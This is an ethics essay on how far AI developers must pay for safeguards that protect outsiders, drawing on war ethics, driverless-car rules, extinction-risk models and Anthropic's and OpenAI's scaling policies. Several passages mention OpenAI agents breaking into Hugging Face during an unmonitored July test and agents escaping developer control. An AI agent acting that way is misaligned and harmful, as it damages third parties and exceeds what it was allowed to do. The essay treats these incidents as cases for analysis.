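McMahan counts soldiers' greater ability as a reason for them to take risks when they also have special ties to the people they defend. A developer has no such ties to most outsiders, so its ability may not create a duty by itself. But ability affects what a precaution costs. If a developer can remove a risk for a tenth of what outsiders would have to spend, leaving outsiders to remove it is wasteful as well as unfair.

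### Differences that strengthen the duty

A soldier who enters a building on foot may die, whereas a developer that delays a launch loses sales. Kasher and Yadlin's most sympathetic argument, that a state needs a strong reason to send a citizen into danger, therefore doesn't carry over to developers, because nobody needs a comparable reason to ask a company for money. The contrast with an army is smaller when outsiders also stand to lose only money or working hours, as Hugging Face mostly did, and the developer could then lose more than it saves them.

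Developers are also volunteers. McMahan thinks that soldiers who enlist freely consent to the risks of the job. He argues that most conscripts have the same duty to bear those risks if conscription is just, but he is unsure about people who enlist because they are too poor to do anything else. An AI company's founders and investors had plenty of alternatives, so they can't claim they had no choice. But choosing a risky business doesn't amount to agreeing to protect the public.

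Finally, developers usually have time to think. Luban suggests that it may be too much to expect a soldier to weigh his life against a civilian's in the middle of a fight. He prefers to ask what the officers who write the rules of engagement should decide. They work in calmer surroundings and, because their own lives aren't at stake, don't have the soldier's natural reason to favor himself. Managers who choose the safeguards for a test are in a similar position, although they may own company shares and so have something to lose.

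Luban also considers the complaint that people who have never been in combat have no right to judge those who have. He replies that civilians should listen to soldiers about what is reasonable in a firefight, but that the rights of the people in danger do not depend only on the experience of those who endanger them. Developers can similarly claim expertise about whether a safeguard would work and what it would cost. That expertise is a reason to consult them, but it does not entitle them to decide alone how much danger outsiders should live with.

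### Differences that weaken the duty

When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the harm depends on his choice as well as the developer's. Something similar happens in war when fighters hide among civilians. McMahan thinks the fighters deserve most of the blame if those civilians die, but that the soldiers who attack the fighters must still take care. Another person's wrongdoing therefore doesn't cancel the duty. But the developer, unlike the soldier, doesn't carry out the attack that causes the harm.

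A closer comparison is a chemical company that leaves a loaded lorry unlocked. A thief who steals the chemicals and kills someone with them is a murderer, but the company should still have locked the lorry, because theft was foreseeable and locks are cheap. A developer's duty to prevent misuse likewise depends heavily on how predictable the misuse is and how easily the developer can stop it. The developer has a stronger duty to prevent harm that a model does without a malicious user, as in the July break-in.

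Another difference is that a developer may impose a tiny risk on each of many millions of people it cannot name, while a soldier outside a house at least knows where the possible victims are. But the people who plan a bombing campaign often know no more than the developer about who will be hurt.

AI risks are also poorly understood, since nobody has records of AI-caused catastrophes comparable to an army's casualty counts. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed estimated, on average, a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took additional precautions. That estimate covers very different outcomes, because catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The researchers describe such figures as summaries of what experts believe, not measured frequencies. A developer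 could not confidently use them to calculate Luban's risk transfer ratio.

This uncertainty is a poor excuse for doing nothing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, argues that designers who know they cannot predict a system's effects are no less responsible for them, and that going ahead despite a grave risk makes them more responsible. This seems right about blame, because the designers chose to act without knowing what would happen. The argument is less helpful for choosing precautions, because a safeguard against a poorly understood danger may turn out to be useless. Developers have the strongest reason to pay for tests and monitoring, which can reduce the uncertainty.

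### Police officers, passers-by and companies with a mission

We expect soldiers to face danger, but we don't normally expect companies to be heroic. McMahan argues that soldiers should face danger because "it is what they have pledged to do and are paid to do," and he says the same of police officers, firefighters, bodyguards and lifeguards. He rejects Margalit and Walzer's suggestion that soldiers have this duty because they have been trained to injure people, since an untrained soldier sent to the battlefield would have the same duty.

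To show that the role matters, McMahan imagines a gang severely beating an innocent person. A police officer can stop the attack in two ways. One is safe for the officer but injures the victim, though much less badly than the gang would. The other leaves the victim unharmed but injures the officer, though less seriously than the first would injure the victim. McMahan thinks the officer should accept the injury, but that a passer-by may choose the option that is safe for himself, and the victim would have no justified complaint.

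By McMahan's criteria, an AI company does not become comparable to a police force by saying that its mission is to protect humanity. The company has made something like a pledge, but its customers pay for a product, its investors expect a return, and nobody has appointed it to guard the public. A mission statement also rarely specifies what sacrifices the company will make.

A promise can still create a duty, especially if the company has gained from making it. Talented people may have joined because they believed the company would put safety first, and legislators may have regulated it less strictly for the same reason. The company would treat these people unfairly if it kept the benefits and dropped the promise. More specific promises create clearer duties. A company that has publicly said it will not release a model until it passes a certain test owes more than one that has merely expressed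 concern for humanity.

Even a developer without such a mission differs from the passer-by who is free to protect himself. The passer-by did not create the danger, and his intervention leaves the victim better off than if he had walked away. OpenAI's agents created the danger to Hugging Face and did not leave it better off. Such a developer is more like someone who practises knife-throwing in a crowded street. He has no professional duty to protect anyone, but he must still make sure that he doesn't hit people, even if that means stopping.

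McMahan's own theory supports this reply. He thinks unjustly conscripted soldiers may lack the professional duty to take risks but may still have other reasons to put civilians' lives first. A professional rescuer owes more than an amateur because of the role, but both have a duty to avoid harming people.

### Handling dangerous materials

Luban compares soldiers with people who handle explosives or dangerous chemicals, and the comparison does not depend on war. He asks more of people who handle such materials than of people who buy large cars, though he acknowledges in a footnote that some have proposed taxing these cars partly because they endanger others.

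Luban supports the comparison with an English case from 1868, *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which a judge said that a person who innocently damages another's property in the course of his own business should bear the loss. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned similarly that the injured person "has done nothing", while the other "has chosen to act". Luban admits that these cases concern who should pay for damage, whereas he is asking who should face a risk. He thinks the two questions are closely connected because exposure to risk is itself a kind of damage. That is debatable, but the comparison doesn't depend on it, because we expect a blasting company to take precautions before anyone is hurt, whether or not the risk counts as damage.

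The blasting company is a good parallel because it is an ordinary business that works for profit and has no duty to defend the public. It must still clear the area and post lookouts at its own expense. If houses are nearby, it may have to use smaller charges or wait until people have left. It gives up money, power and speed, much as a developer does when it makes a model safer.

AI agents also differ from explosives, which engineers understand well and which affect a limited area when they go off. An agent can act in places its developer never considered. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which considers holding developers criminally liable without proof of fault, compares agents that escape their developers' control to chemicals that leak into waterways. This comparison fits the Hugging Face break-in fairly well, but it would be strange to apply it to a translation program that occasionally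 chooses the wrong word. The developer of such a program is more like the owner of the large car, so the comparison with hazardous materials applies only when there is good reason to think a system is dangerous.

### The German rules for driverless cars

Road traffic is another test case without soldiers. In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission on the ethics of driverless cars, whose members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The ninth of the 20 rules in the report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) is that parties involved in generating mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". For example, a car should not save its passengers from a crash by swerving into someone on the pavement. Bird & Bird's *guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017) describes the rules as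 non-binding recommendations. In August 2017, however, the German government adopted a plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017).

The commission said that self-protection is not automatically less important than protecting innocent people, and that nobody has a duty to give up his life for others just because he is using a car. These principles can conflict, as in the commission's example of a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. Rule 9 seems to favour driving over the cliff, but the passenger has no duty to die. The commission concluded that programmers cannot settle such dilemmas in a way that is beyond ethical question.

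A developer choosing between a safeguard and some revenue does not face this conflict, because no one at the company would have to die for it to adopt the safeguard. In that respect, the German rule is easier to apply to AI companies than to the cars it was written for.

The commission also required driverless cars to cause less harm overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that this is necessary but not sufficient. If driverless cars halved the number of deaths, but everyone they killed or injured was a child getting on or off a school bus, few people would find this acceptable. Koopman and Widen observe that saving 1,000 lives does not entitle someone to commit a homicide. They also call such a shift in harm risk transfer, and they cite a European expert group's recommendation that no category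 of road user should face more harm than before, even if the total falls.

They also notice a transfer of risk that resembles OpenAI's test. When companies test unfinished cars on public roads, people who use the roads now may face extra danger so that later road users will be safer. Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International that a company should make risk transfer and several other features of its cars acceptable before pursuing goals such as profit.

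However, a strict ban on risk transfer can increase total deaths. If a car would save 1,000 passengers and kill 100 additional pedestrians, keeping it off the road would mean 900 more deaths. Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding risk transfer may limit the safety benefits of driverless cars, but they argue largely from what the public will tolerate, which is weaker evidence about what is right. A better response would be to redesign the car so that it endangers pedestrians no more than human drivers do, even if it then costs more or travels more slowly.

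### How driving software can divide the risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built software that attempts this. It considers many possible paths for a car and estimates the risk of injury that each path creates for each road user. It rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk if there is an alternative. It then gives the remaining paths a score based partly on risk, where a lower score is better:

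*risk score = average risk + inequality of risk + worst possible injury − allowance for responsibility*

The programmers can give these terms different weights. The last term makes the software count a person's risk somewhat less if that person is responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. In line with Luban's point about creating danger, the software treats drivers of cars and lorries as always a little responsible, even when they drive perfectly, because their vehicles are heavy and do most of the damage in a crash.

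In 2,000 simulated traffic situations, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their program with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their program left the car's risk at a similar level but significantly lowered the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, who gained more safety than the car lost. In Luban's terms, switching to the selfish program would have a risk transfer ratio above one. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car, because a collision injures them more.

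These results are encouraging but limited. The other road users in the simulation did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the allowance for responsibility. In the simulated accidents, other road users as a group suffered about as much harm with either program. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

Driving software can also assess risk from the wrong perspective. An automated car may calculate that it is safe to cut in front of a slower car, but doing so can frighten the people in that car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) therefore proposes software that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user. An AI developer that assesses a test only from inside the company could overlook outsiders in the same way.

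Passengers may accept a car that protects other people at their expense. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a driverless car between two other road users. The middle was the safest place for the car, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even though this made a collision more likely. They did so to about the same extent when they imagined sitting in the driverless car themselves. In a follow-up, 92% of participants knew that the middle was safest for them, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the result. Participants gave cyclists only slightly more space than a car with one passenger.

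Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, found very similar preferences among almost 11,000 people in eight countries. People seem less generous when a crash is certain. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that what people want a car to do then depends strongly on whether they imagine being a passenger or a pedestrian.

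Another study, by Habla and colleagues, suggests that people are reluctant to shift harm to someone outside the car. Healthcare Economist (2024) quotes their finding that the average respondent would sacrifice the first pedestrian only if doing so spared between two and six passengers.

All these choices were hypothetical, so the participants risked nothing. They are evidence that many people approve of accepting a small risk to spare others a larger one, but they do not show what people would do if the risk to themselves were real.

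### Which duties need the military comparison

Even if the comparison with soldiers failed completely, a developer would still have to take precautions against the dangers it creates and bear at least some of the cost. Blasting companies and carmakers have this duty without having a special role like a soldier's. Putting outsiders in serious danger to avoid a small expense would also still be wrong, because it treats their lives as worth very little.

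The military comparison is needed to support a stronger demand, that developers give up more than outsiders stand to lose. Luban thinks soldiers should sometimes accept a larger risk to spare civilians a smaller one, and he bases this on professional honour. McMahan bases soldiers' additional duties mainly on what they have promised and are paid to do. A developer has such duties only as far as it has made comparable promises. Without those promises, it need not meet the stronger demand, but it can still have to spend a great deal of money when lives are at risk.

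## Does it matter that the people put at risk may also benefit?

AI developers often point out that outsiders gain from AI too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei hopes AI will compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, which Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* describes as the central idea of Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. If Amodei is right, some of the people a developer endangers will live longer because of what it builds. Doctors put patients at risk for the patients' own good, and a developer might say it does the same for the public.

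### The hundred prisoners

In his work on war, Jeff McMahan gives an account of when such a benefit matters. He imagines an army that intervenes in another country to protect civilians from their government, which has imprisoned a hundred innocent people and will kill fifty of them, chosen at random. The army can prevent this in two ways. One will kill five of the prisoners as a side effect, and the other will kill five neutral civilians who have nothing to do with the conflict.

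McMahan thinks the army should choose the option that kills five prisoners. It raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, so every prisoner has reason to want it, including the five who will die. The neutral civilians have nothing to gain and would die for other people's sake. McMahan calls the prisoners *expected beneficiaries*, meaning people whose overall risk of harm an action lowers even though it exposes them to a new risk. The neutral civilians are *bystanders* because the action does not lower their overall risk.

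He counts a civilian as an expected beneficiary only if she is safer overall, considering both how likely she is to suffer harm and how bad it would be. She does not qualify because soldiers hand out lollipops before a battle, or even because the war will make her so much richer that the money outweighs a tiny chance of being killed.

This excludes much of what AI developers offer outsiders, such as cheaper services or higher pension returns. A utilitarian would count these gains, and Hansson might count them as part of a fair exchange of risks and benefits. On McMahan's account, these gains do not weaken a person's claim not to be harmed.

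One objection is that people's prospects change. A civilian may be an expected beneficiary of a war when it begins and later find herself in the path of an attack that can only make her worse off, and it is unclear why her earlier prospects should count against her. McMahan replies that no army could carry out a strategy if each attack had to benefit everyone it endangered. All the civilians had reason to want the strategy at the start, knowing that some of them would become victims, so the army can justify it even to those who do.

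This reply relies on people's prospects beforehand, so it shares some of the problems of the *ex ante* view of risk, which permits leaving the hostage in the weak glass box to die. It also applies only to the harmful steps that the strategy needs. A developer might argue that its whole series of releases makes everyone safer, even though some releases will hurt somebody. That could justify a release the series depends on, but not leaving out a safeguard that the series could have included.

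People who stand to benefit from an action have a weaker claim not to be put at risk by it, but they still have one. McMahan thinks NATO could permissibly shift some of the risk of the Kosovo war onto the Kosovo Albanians it was defending, but that it shifted nearly all of the risk, far more than the benefit could justify.

### Who benefits from a particular release?

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A large hospital and a small clinic each have a 4% chance of a serious break-in each year. If the developer releases the model, criminals can use it, which adds 1 percentage point to the risk for both. The hospital's security staff can also use it to fix flaws, which lowers the hospital's risk by 2 points, but the clinic has no security staff. The developer could pay to check who its users are, which would reduce the risk added by criminals from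 1 point to 0.2.

| Yearly risk of a break-in | No release | Release without checks | Release with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Clinic | 4% | 5% | 4.2% |

The hospital is expected to benefit from the release with or without checks, but the clinic is a bystander. A developer's claim that outsiders benefit may therefore be true of the hospital but not the clinic.

Even the hospital has grounds to complain if the developer skips the checks, because it is safer than it would be without the model but could have been safer. In deciding whether to run the checks, the developer has to compare releasing the model with them and releasing it without them, and both organisations do worse without them. The benefit of AI as a whole is irrelevant to that decision, because outsiders would get it either way. For the same reason, whatever outsiders gained from OpenAI's July test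 does not excuse running it without monitors.

Some safeguards do take away part of the benefit. If the developer removed the model's ability to find flaws, the hospital and the clinic would both return to a 4% risk. Compared with a release without checks, the hospital's risk would be one percentage point higher and the clinic's one point lower. McMahan thinks it is wrong to move a burden from beneficiaries to bystanders unless this greatly reduces the total harm. Here the total is the same, so the hospital's gain does not justify the clinic's loss. If there were ten such hospitals for every clinic, the developer would have a much better case for keeping the ability.

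A developer might answer that it didn't have to release anything, so people who are better off than before have no right to complain. McMahan's own examples give this some support. He allows the passer-by who stops the gang to protect himself at the victim's expense. He also notes that if countries had to bear all the risks of a humanitarian intervention, fewer would intervene, and the people who needed help would suffer. Similarly, a small team might have a useful model that it could not afford to release with every safeguard.

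But a company that would still release its model if it had to pay for the checks is not in this position. The passer-by is also trying to avoid an injury. If he hurt the victim merely to save money, it would be much less clear that she had no complaint.

### Could AI lower everyone's risk of death?

Outsiders are most likely to benefit in McMahan's sense through better health. Disease threatens everyone, so a technology that cured enough diseases could lower a person's overall risk even if the technology itself was dangerous.

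The economist Charles Jones has worked out how much danger this might justify. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks what one-off chance of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for the benefits of AI. His answer, for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, is:

*highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if nothing goes wrong)*

The 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. In its model, AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The result depends heavily on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is about 1, doubling someone's consumption adds about as much to her well-being whether she is rich or poor, but when γ is 2 or 3, it adds much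 less if she is already rich.

| γ | Faster growth only | Longer lives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

Jones gives the figures for faster growth and for both benefits together. The figures for longer lives alone come from using his formula with growth kept at 2%.

When γ is 2 or 3, extra wealth has little effect on the acceptable risk. At a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would raise it only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer lives have a large effect because, as Jones says, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. His model therefore suggests that someone who follows McMahan and ignores wealth could still accept a risk of about 25%. But this depends entirely on AI lowering the death rate. If AI only makes people richer, nobody is an expected beneficiary in the strict sense.

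Jones says he is not trying to settle whether to shut down AI. His figures compare having AI with never having it. They leave out the possibility of making it safer first, though he notes that spending on safety may lower the risk and that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include a pause, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is best under some assumptions. Someone who would accept a 25% risk if there were no alternative still has good reason to want a developer to reduce it to 5%.

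### Bostrom's surgery

Jones counts people who have not been born yet. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today, which makes his argument easier to apply to a particular outsider. He thinks that building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has roughly 40 years left. If AI could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise the average person's life expectancy as long as the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfied:

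*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%*

If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Probably not everyone below the 97% limit counts as an expected beneficiary. The rescue in McMahan's example made each prisoner more likely to survive. Someone who accepts a 90% risk from AI raises her life expectancy from 40 years to 140, but she will probably die almost at once. This lowers her overall risk of harm only if losing centuries she never expected to have is a harm comparable to being killed now, and that loss seems more like missing out on a fortune. The argument that she is an expected beneficiary is much stronger if cancer will otherwise kill her at 50.

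Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and so losing an 80% chance of a very long life, which lowers her overall chance of that life by about 2 points. The gain and loss from waiting are therefore nearly equal, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

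In a more detailed version of the argument, Bostrom assumes that researchers will make the fastest progress on safety just after they have a superintelligent system to study. He concludes that developers should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should develop the system quickly and then often pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its head start for extra precautions. So even if there is a strong argument for hurrying, a developer may have to give up time when its system is most dangerous.

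Bostrom says his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not support any particular policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In the online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not defend its exclusive focus on existing people as the correct view all things considered.

### Who agreed, and who would get the benefit?

A heart patient decides for herself whether to have surgery. Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and again demands collective consent, from a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that people want the bargain. He suspects that the average person would find it absurd to be offered a life of 1,000 years in return for accepting even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. A survey might prove him wrong. But a surgeon who operates on a competent patient without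 asking wrongs her even if the operation is in her interest. McMahan's soldiers have an excuse for not asking the prisoners, who are locked up and about to die, but AI developers don't have that excuse.

A single decision also can't suit everyone. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people do. Jones expects poor people to be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. If they are right, a long delay could protect comfortable people while harming those who are already badly off, which is a serious objection to delay.

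However, both models assume that the benefits reach everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of countries that lead in AI might gain more than others, but he sets this aside in his paper. Extinction would kill people in rich and poor countries alike, whereas new treatments might be available mainly in rich ones. Suppose AI adds 20 years to the life of anyone who gets the treatment, but a woman in a poor country, who has 40 years left to live, has only a one in ten chance of getting it. Her expected gain is two years, and the highest risk that would not shorten her life expectancy is just under 5%, compared with 33% if she were certain to get the treatment. If she has no chance of getting it, she is a bystander. A developer that justifies endangering her by appealing to longer lives therefore has a reason to help make the treatment available to her.

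The benefit is also speculative. Jones's halved death rate and Bostrom's 1,400 years are assumptions, and neither writer presents evidence that AI will achieve them. Bostrom doubts that systems slightly less advanced than superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because new medicines have to go through long trials and then reach patients around the world. It is even harder to show that one model released this month will save many lives, or that delaying it four weeks would delay a cure by as long.

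A model might still contribute to later, more powerful models that cure diseases. But Jones observes that AI capable of transforming living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. If a developer counts those possible cures as a benefit of releasing today's model, it must also count the dangers of the later models as part of the risk.

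## Do shareholders, rivals or national security excuse a developer that will not pay?

A developer can accept that outsiders have a claim to protection and still say that it isn't free to pay for it, because its managers spend other people's money, a competitor may overtake it while it waits, and its government may want the technology quickly. These are understandable reasons for wanting to go ahead, but they can excuse the developer only if it could offer them to the people it endangers.

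### What managers owe to investors

Investors expect a return on their money, and some of them are pension funds whose members have little else to retire on. A founder can give away her own shares to help strangers, but it is less clear that she may spend her investors' money that way.

McMahan argues against excuses of this kind in his reply to Kasher and Yadlin, who claim that a state's duty to its soldiers lets the soldiers shift risk to foreign civilians. He imagines that his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and, because she has a special duty to protect him, tells him to keep himself safe even if he harms bystanders as a side effect. Her instruction doesn't make it permissible to harm them. He could not justify the harm to his victims by saying it helped his mother do her duty, and he may do no more to them than if he were an orphan.

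The same reasoning applies to a company. Investors may not endanger strangers to protect their own savings, and they don't gain that right by hiring a manager. McMahan also points out that Kasher and Yadlin's argument would give Israeli soldiers a permission that Palestinian fighters could never have, however just their cause, because Palestinians have no state with a duty to protect them. If duties to shareholders were an excuse, a listed company could likewise expose outsiders to risks that a charity running the same test could not.

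There may be a limit to how much a company can ask its investors to lose. McMahan considers a similar limit on the sacrifice a state may demand from its citizens. He replies that a sacrifice too great to force on citizens is certainly too great to force on foreigners. A state that can avoid defeat only by forcing too much on one group or the other has to accept defeat. A developer whose investors refuse to fund a necessary safeguard faces a much smaller loss, since it may only have to drop a product.

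Investors' losses still count as a cost, as anybody's would, when we ask whether a precaution is worth taking. But the manager's promise to look after investors doesn't give their losses extra weight.

The philosopher Joseph Heath reaches a similar conclusion from a theory more favorable to profit. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that we allow companies to pursue profit because competition then tends to put resources to good use. This benefit to everyone justifies managers in putting investors first. But competition has this effect only when prices reflect costs, so a company must not profit from *market failures*, such as costs that fall on outsiders. Heath thinks companies should keep these costs down even where imposing them is legal, and should not oppose regulation that would correct the failure.

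On this view, a manager who pays for monitoring during a dangerous test is forgoing profit that investors had no right to, not giving away their money. Economists commonly object that when a market has several failures, correcting just one may not improve the result. If a careful company loses all its customers to a careless one, outsiders may be no safer. This objection is serious, but it concerns rivals, not what managers owe to investors.

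A defender of shareholders could reply that special obligations change what we may do. For example, parents may spend money on their own children that would do more good elsewhere. Luban answers that partiality is appropriate only in some matters. Nobody thinks a court should give a bank robber a shorter sentence because he is a fellow citizen, and Luban would find it creepy if a blood donor insisted that only Americans receive her blood. He also doubts that we can draw conclusions about fellow citizens from how people treat those they love, since most fellow citizens are strangers. The same doubt applies to shareholders, since most of them are strangers to the manager.

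Luban's distinction between defending one's own people and not harming anyone also applies to managers. A manager has a special duty to protect investors from fraud, waste and foolish bets, but not from the cost of making the company's own products safe. Similarly, a trustee must pay the trust's debts even though she may not give its money to charity. A developer has a stronger case for putting investors first when it did not create the danger, for example when it is deciding whether to fund hospitals' defenses against other companies' models.

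### What a public-benefit company can do

Some developers have a legal form that allows such sacrifices. Anthropic is a Delaware *public benefit corporation*, and OpenAI's commercial arm became one in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

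Managers of a Delaware public benefit corporation can't say that the law forbids them to put safety ahead of profit, because it requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of others the company affects. The excuse is weak even for ordinary companies, because American courts give their directors wide discretion. But the duty to balance interests doesn't determine how much weight each of them gets, and outsiders can't sue to enforce it, because Delaware reserves that right for stockholders with a large enough stake.

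Much therefore depends on who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

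Investors also have little ground to complain about a company's safety spending if they were warned before buying shares that its returns were unclear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged this uncertainty, while stressing that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

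The excuse about rivals is harder to dismiss because it appeals to outsiders' own safety. If a careful developer slows down, a careless one may take the lead, which could put everyone in more danger.

Anthropic has gradually given this argument a larger place in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That version made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower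 its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the risk. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and urge the US government to act.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, built the exception into the policy's structure. Anthropic now has one list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another of more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It says of the second list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, explains why. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

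When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons less related to competition. Anthropic often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results made a weak public case for collective action. Governments had acted slowly and shifted their focus to economic competitiveness. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since a report by the research institute RAND described the highest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible".

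Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but a company that cannot secure a model can still refrain from building it. Anthropic's promise to pause was meant for that case. Anthropic also says it introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost. So competition had not yet made precautions unaffordable when Anthropic gave up its promise.

### The appendix on competitors

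In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do. Two of these promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
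| All competitors with such models clearly have strong safeguards | Yes, until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from what Anthropic leaves out. It is also the situation people worry about most. One careless competitor is enough to make the second promise lapse. Neither promise to delay applies when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, because it needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about them first. In the first row, Anthropic promises no more delay than its lead allows.

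These clauses may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. The threshold requires AI progress to double in speed, and METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that it had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic would probably struggle to show that it has a clear lead, since Mowshowitz says it lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter.

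The appendix sets out only what Anthropic must do. The company says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and on 30 November it announced a six-week delay to a new model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). But outsiders can't base their plans on a company's willingness to consider a pause, and they could more easily hold it to a promise.

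Critics object mostly to the broken promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He also reports the reply of Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change and thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and a founder of Hugging Face, but also a founder of xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them.

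The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published the February rewrite with its reasons. The rest of the complaint has some force, because Anthropic has gained from its reputation for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many of the company's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. If the promise to pause was one of those practices, Anthropic owed these recruits more than an explanation of the rewrite.

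Anthropic's reasoning also supports a narrower exception than the one it adopted. If the company worries that pausing could leave the world less safe, it could promise to pause unless it can show that pausing would have that effect. It would then have to pause when the effect was uncertain.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, has included an exception of this narrower kind since April 2025. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

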